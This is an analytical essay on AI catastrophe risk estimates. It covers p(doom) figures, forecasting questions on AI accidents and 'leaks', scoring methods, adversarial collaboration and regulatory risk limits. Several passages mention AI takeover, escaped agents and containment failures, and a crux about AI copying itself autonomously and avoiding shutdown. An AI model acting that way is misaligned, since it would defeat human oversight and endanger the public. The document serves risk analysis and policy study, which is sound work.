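The tournament's figures also don't show how many of the remaining 75–82% of catastrophes would be unrecoverable. Forecasters have good reason to avoid that question, because nobody could settle it by a fixed date. The 2026 panel did consider authoritarian government, and its median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. This is far from an estimate of permanent worldwide dictatorship, because those two countries could become democratic again and the other six could remain democratic throughout.

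### One person, several probabilities

One person's estimate can depend on which outcome the question asks about. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave separate probabilities for several outcomes that people often call doom. He defined "powerful AI" as AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% |
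| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| – because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| – for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

Christiano has given estimates of 11%, 20%, 22% and 46%, and any of them could fairly be called his "p(doom)". The 46% estimate comes closest to measuring the probability of existential catastrophe. It is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for other permanent mistakes, such as a dystopia that people create themselves.

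The table gives no estimate for extinction. The death of most humans could leave billions alive, so the 20% is an upper limit on extinction within those ten years. The 11% is half of the 22%, which suggests that Christiano thought many AI takeovers would leave most people alive. Such a takeover belongs in the unrecoverable tier if it is permanent, but an estimate based on deaths would not count it.

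Most of these rows also have an unusual horizon, which starts when somebody builds powerful AI. Comparing the 20% with a forecast for 2050 would require another estimate of when that will happen. Christiano wrote that his numbers were imprecise and could change from one day to the next, so small differences between the rows mean little.

Most public estimates are much less specific. According to Axios, Elon Musk has put his p(doom) at around 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a "catastrophic outcome" at 10–25%. The Axios report gives no date or threshold for either estimate, so their overlap isn't evidence that the two men agree.

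Axios quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, as putting the chance of doom at 10–20%. In September 2026, he told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" of the risk that AI wipes out humanity in the next ten years, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). The two figures seem compatible, because the second covers a narrower outcome with a deadline and is no higher than the first. Hinton has also said that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

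### The forecasts closest to a leak

The forecasting website Metaculus has two questions about AI accidents that are closer to a leak than anything in the surveys. *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* covers events that cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of economic damage. In December 2024, its 36 forecasters gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 30.5%. The second question has the same cause and deadline but a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. In January 2025, its 135 forecasters gave a median of 75% and a mean of 64.1%.

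The 75% is not the probability of a major leak, although the lower threshold is close to the one for a major leak. Software that runs a power grid could malfunction and cause a deadly blackout without leaving the machines it was authorised to use. A spy who stole a model's weights and used them to make a weapon would cause a major leak without any malfunction. The two kinds of event overlap, but neither includes the other, so the 75% isn't an upper limit on the probability of a major leak either.

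The disagreement at the higher threshold is harder to explain than the one between FRI and the Delphi study. FRI's criteria are easier to meet in almost every respect, since they require 50 deaths or $100 billion and allow any AI-driven cause. Yet FRI's figures imply a 15.5% chance by 2031, compared with 25% on Metaculus by the end of that year. Intangible harm, special conditions and the choice of a mean can't explain this gap. "Economic damage" might include indirect losses, such as a fall in share prices, that FRI's forecasters would leave out. Otherwise, the groups most likely just disagree, and 36 people is a small group.

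An analyst can still use a general forecast as a starting point for leaks by estimating what share of the harm would come through one:

P(disaster through a leak) = P(AI disaster) × share of such disasters that come through a leak.

FRI's 15.5% and an invented share of 10% give about a 1.6% chance of a leak causing a disaster of that size by 2031. A share of 1% gives about 0.16%. The panel's reasons are only a rough guide to which share is closer to the truth. Errors in critical infrastructure, one of the two sources the panel expected most often, would usually happen inside the system's authorised boundary. A cyberattack could come from an escaped agent or stolen weights, but also from a paying customer, which usually isn't a leak.

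The result would also be lower than the chance of a major leak under the five-part definition. A leak that did $20 billion of damage and killed nobody would be major but fall short of FRI's threshold. Including such cases would require a forecast with a $1 billion threshold, but the Metaculus question with that threshold covers only malfunctions.

All of these survey and Metaculus figures predate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The forecasters may have allowed for such an escape, but none had seen one on that scale. Their answers could be different now, and a new survey that asked about leaks directly would be more useful than adjusting the old figures.

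## Deciding how far to rely on an estimate

Analysts would still have to decide how far to trust the answers to a survey about leaks. The forecasts with the highest stakes are the hardest to check, because analysts can wait to see whether a small disaster happens by the deadline but can't do the same for extinction.

### Scoring forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score,

(forecast − outcome)²,

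where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 80% to something that happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and one who gave it 30% scores 0.49.

Luck can decide a forecaster's score on a single question, so researchers average scores over many. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* describes forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. One team collected more than a million forecasts of over 500 events, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu report in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* that forecasters who have been accurate tend to stay accurate, which is a reason to give their next forecast more weight.

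For AI leaks, scoring forecasts against what happens works less well the worse the outcome is. Anyone can score a forecast that another containment failure will become public within a year. People can also score forecasts after a recoverable disaster, but major leaks may be so rare that it would take decades to collect enough results for a useful average. People living under a permanent dictatorship could never confirm that it would last forever. Only survivors could score a forecast of extinction, so they would always give a forecast of 0% a perfect score, even if the real chance had been 50%.

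A forecaster's track record is a poor guide to their skill at predicting rare events, even events that people survive. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it one in a million, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores differ by only 0.0001. For an everyday event that does happen, the scores for forecasts of 70% and 80% differ by 0.05, which is 500 times as much. Someone who greatly exaggerates every tiny risk can therefore still have an excellent record.

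In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) calculated how many forecasts it would take to detect a forecaster who overestimates the probability of very unlikely events. They compared one forecaster who always gives the true probability with another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first has the better Brier score, or about 100 million with the logarithmic score, another common measure of accuracy. A test made up only of unlikely events would need far fewer, but there have been no AI catastrophes to include in it.

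The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who makes the opposite mistake and assigns 0% to something that happens. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people who are unsure have a reason to choose the higher end of their range.

### Checking what can be checked

The best substitute for scoring an extinction forecast is to score the same people on AI questions with earlier deadlines. FRI did this for its 2022 tournament. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to advances in AI that later happened, and experts in the field gave 24.6%.

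This weakens a common reason for preferring the superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe, which is their better record on other subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote before these results came out, thought the superforecasters' numbers deserved weight if anyone's did. But the averages cover only advances that happened. A well-calibrated person who gives 10% to each of 100 possible advances should see about ten of them happen, and their average forecast for those ten will be 10%. Measuring bias also requires the forecasts for advances that didn't happen. Someone who misjudges how fast AI improves can also still be right about how dangerous it is.

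Analysts can also test the model behind an estimate by checking whether it correctly predicts smaller, more common disasters, as *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) suggests. A model of AI leaks might also predict how many containment failures become public each year. Asteroid researchers use thousands of small impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen, which works because large and small asteroids obey the same physics. But an AI catastrophe might depend on abilities that weaker systems lack, so a model that predicts small leaks well could still be badly wrong about large ones.

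In the 2022 tournament, FRI also rewarded people for predicting one another's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. It has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as forecasts of the effects of COVID-19 policies. But people who share a mistake can predict each other's answers well. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the tournament's medians are now public, so future participants could start from them.

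### *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*

Argument might settle a dispute about extinction if scores can't. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree study their disagreement together. FRI published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and summarised them in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

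Eleven of the study's 22 participants were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts in the field), and the other eleven were experts worried about AI. For eight weeks they read, debated online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
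| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. Many participants said the arguments they heard were not what changed their forecasts. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

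The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds about 2100. The answer to one of the best would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points that separated the median pair. A strong crux for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself autonomously and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would persuade them. Another informative question was whether their peers would change their minds.

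The two groups' estimates were much closer on the 1,000-year question than on the 2100 one, partly because the horizon was longer and partly because the outcome was broader, including large falls in population and very low well-being. Quoting only the 2100 estimates makes the groups look further apart about AI than they are. The sceptics expected the world to keep changing slowly, while the concerned group compared AI to the arrival of humans, who drove many large mammals to extinction.

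FRI chose people because they disagreed, so the study can't show what a typical expert thinks. It suggests, though, that eight weeks of careful discussion may barely change people's views. This can also happen outside AI. When *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars about adversarial collaborations in general, about 34% reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said that it was complicated.

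### Percentages or "1 in X"

How a question is asked can change the answer far more than those eight weeks of argument did. As part of the 2022 tournament, Karger and colleagues surveyed 912 college graduates and asked for probabilities as percentages. In a follow-up, they gave people from the same sample some examples of probabilities and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Median answer, by 2100 | As a percentage | As 1 in X |
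|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The percentage answers are about 750,000 and 600,000 times higher. It's unclear how much of this comes from the format, because the examples may also have made people think of very small numbers. They included a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn becomes US president. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the same examples as percentages.

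In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an FRI employee wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it was probably smaller in the tournament, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter. A tenfold drop would take the experts' median for extinction through AI from 3% to 0.3%, below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

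FRI's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* gives a more general reason for caution. People usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. A survey about extinction can therefore raise the estimates it collects.

The format also affects how readers interpret an estimate. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people may think a 1-in-700 chance is higher than a 1-in-500 chance because 700 is the larger number. Probabilities below 1% are easier to compare as frequencies with the same denominator, such as 3 in a million and 10 in a million. Analysts collecting estimates could ask for each one in both formats and treat a large difference as a sign that the person has no stable estimate.

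### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a number to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none works here. The first is to use past events, but nothing similar has happened. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory, as people can for asteroids, but there isn't one for AI. The third is personal judgement, which varies widely and which no track record can support. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

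They also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and that "a forecaster guessed 10%" is not such an explanation. This matters most when a policy imposes a large burden that falls much more heavily on some people than on others, as with a ban on publishing model weights.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because of the self-selection that Bates described among experts and a similar effect among forecasters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried. This is consistent with self-selection, but also with people finding good reasons to worry as they learn about the subject.

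#### Replies

One reply is that governments can't avoid choosing, because doing nothing is also a choice. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the Challenger space shuttle, whose engineers warned of danger without large statistical trials to draw on.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that uncertainty affects arguments against restricting AI development as well as arguments for it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions partly because they think restrictions would probably increase existential risk. That is also a forecast about something nobody has observed, and the essay gives no better evidence for it. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high.

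Replacing numbers with words wouldn't remove the guesswork either. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Lina Khan, then head of the American competition regulator, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They take this as evidence that numbers are a poor way to communicate, but without the number nobody would have discovered how differently she used the word "optimist".

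In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes reporting ignorance separately from the probability estimate. Suppose a die has three visible sides, one marked with a star and two blank, and three hidden sides. Between one and four of the six sides have a star, so the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 (which Lohn calls "belief") and at most 4/6 ("plausibility"). Someone asked for a single probability might say 1/3, based on the visible sides, which would hide how little they know.

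For AI, Lohn proposes asking experts to divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An answer of 25%, 75% and 0% implies a probability of 25%. So does an answer of 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%, if the ignorance is left out, because 0.1 is a quarter of 0.4. The first expert claims to know a good deal and the second almost nothing, but a survey that asked only for a single probability would not show this difference.

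Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a single median estimate is a poor justification for an expensive restriction. Their argument is much weaker for the lower severity tiers, because people can count containment failures and will be able to score forecasts of them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of clearly defined AI milestones for the same reason.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Very low estimates have a different weakness. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out that a calculation gives the chance of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

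P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a safety assessment puts the risk of a catastrophe from an AI test at one in a billion. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the assessment has a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 1%. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the assessment's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. Making the calculated risk even smaller would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. With the same chance of a flaw and the same risk if there is one, the total would still be one in 100,000.

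Ord and colleagues use a milder example, in which the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed and the risk is only one in a thousand if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million. They consider that chance of a flaw optimistic because, by one statistical estimate, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals.

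An estimate can be wrong because of a flaw in its theory, model or arithmetic. In 1954, an American nuclear test called Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4–8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the underlying physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. An influential safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory depended on about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, far above the calculated risk of less than two in a billion a year. Two researchers found a gap in the argument after the collider had been running for five years, though their corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny.

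The same reasoning applies to Fouchier's claim that his bird flu laboratory would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that his argument is flawed, and that if it is, the true risk is 0.01% a year, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure. The overall risk is then about one in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times Fouchier's figure. Given Lipsitch and Inglesby's objections, a 50% chance of a flaw seems more reasonable, which gives a risk of 0.005% a year, or one outbreak in 20,000 years.

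Allowing for a possible flaw in the calculation nearly always raises an estimate as low as one in a billion, because the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. With a moderate estimate such as 10%, a flaw could just as easily mean the risk is lower than calculated, so the argument gives no reason to raise the survey estimates of several per cent.

Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and people should take a one-in-a-billion estimate at face value, a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million would raise the overall estimate to about one in 10 million. A second, independent safety argument reduces the danger, because both would have to fail. For an AI test, the second argument could rest on a physical barrier that still works if the developer has misjudged what the agent can do.

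### Limits on acceptable risk

A risk estimate can guide a decision only if somebody has decided how much risk is too much. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose in *Affirmative safety* that regulators set limits and require developers to prove they stay below them. For "widespread loss of control", in which AI systems escape human control and might cause extinction or other catastrophic harm, their example limit is one in 100,000. They stress that this and their other limits are only illustrations.

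AI Impacts collected limits that scientists have set or accepted for risks to all of humanity. The table shows them alongside the limit from *Affirmative safety*, all written with the same denominator.

| Who | Risk | Chances in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur Compton, Manhattan Project | The first atomic bomb sets the atmosphere on fire | 3 |
| Physicists at CERN, 1999 | A particle collider destroys the Earth | 0.02 |
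| Adrian Kent, physicist | Human extinction, per year | 0.000000001 |
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | Extinction from AI that could answer humanity's greatest questions | Perhaps 20,000 |
| Wasil and colleagues | Widespread loss of control of AI | 10 |

Kent criticised the physicists at CERN for calling their figure "safe and stringent". Over ten years, it meant an average of 120 deaths, and he wrote that nobody would allow the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people. By the same arithmetic, a one-in-100,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive today means an average of 80,000 deaths. Aaronson's limit means an average of 160 million, though he would accept that risk only in return for an enormous benefit.

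Nobody can apply Wasil and colleagues' limit without knowing what period it covers and whether it applies to each developer or to all of them together. If ten developers each ran a risk of one in 100,000 every year for ten years, the total risk would be about one in 1,000. The paper's table also allows a one-in-1,000 chance of an unprecedented concentration of power without adequate precautions. That is 100 times more lenient than the limit for loss of control, although a permanent concentration of power would also be an unrecoverable catastrophe. Anyone who adopts such limits should check that they match the severity tiers.

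Suppose the limit is one in 100,000 a year for all AI systems together. The sceptics in the 2023 study gave a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, which averages 1.6 in 100,000 a year over 77 years. The concerned group's 20% averages about 260 in 100,000. Both are above the limit, so the groups' huge disagreement doesn't affect the verdict. (Existential catastrophe and widespread loss of control are not quite the same event, so this comparison is rough.)

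The conclusion is less clear for leaks alone. If leaks accounted for 1% of the risk (a made-up share), the sceptics' estimate would fall to about 0.016 in 100,000 a year, well below the limit, and the concerned group's to 2.6, which is above it. The regulator would then have to choose between the two estimates or find better evidence.

A developer that wants to prove it meets such a limit also has to allow for mistakes in its proof. If there is a 1% chance that its safety case is flawed, the risk if it is flawed has to stay below 0.1%, because 1% of 0.1% already equals the limit of one in 100,000.

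### Decisions that don't depend on the exact number

Regulators can also work out how likely a disaster has to be for a safeguard to be worth its cost:

break-even probability = cost / (loss × share of the risk it removes).

Suppose a leak could cause a recoverable disaster costing $1 trillion, and experts put the chance of this over ten years at from 0.1% to 5%. All the figures in the table are invented.

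| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut test networks off from the internet | $100 million | 50% | 0.02% | Yes, even at 0.1% |
| Rebuild all laboratories to a higher security standard | $10 billion | 50% | 2% | Only if the risk is above 2% |
| Stop testing dangerous agents for ten years | $200 billion | 90% | 22% | No, even at 5% |

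Cutting off the test networks is worthwhile at both ends of the range, so the regulator doesn't need to know which expert is right. Whether the rebuilding is worthwhile does depend on that, so Bates's advice to pay for more research applies there. A wider range could change any of these answers.

The ten-year stop looks much better if it would also prevent extinction. Valuing eight billion lives at $1 million each gives a loss of $8,000 trillion, even without counting future generations, and lowers the break-even probability for extinction to about 0.003%. The decision then depends on whether the chance of extinction through a leak is above or below that figure. No scoring record could settle this, and the wording of a survey question might reverse the answer.

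A range of probabilities also can't settle a disagreement about whether a measure lowers the risk at all. If stopping tests at careful companies shifted the testing to careless ones, a higher estimate of the danger would strengthen the case against stopping. The regulator would first have to find out where the tests would go.
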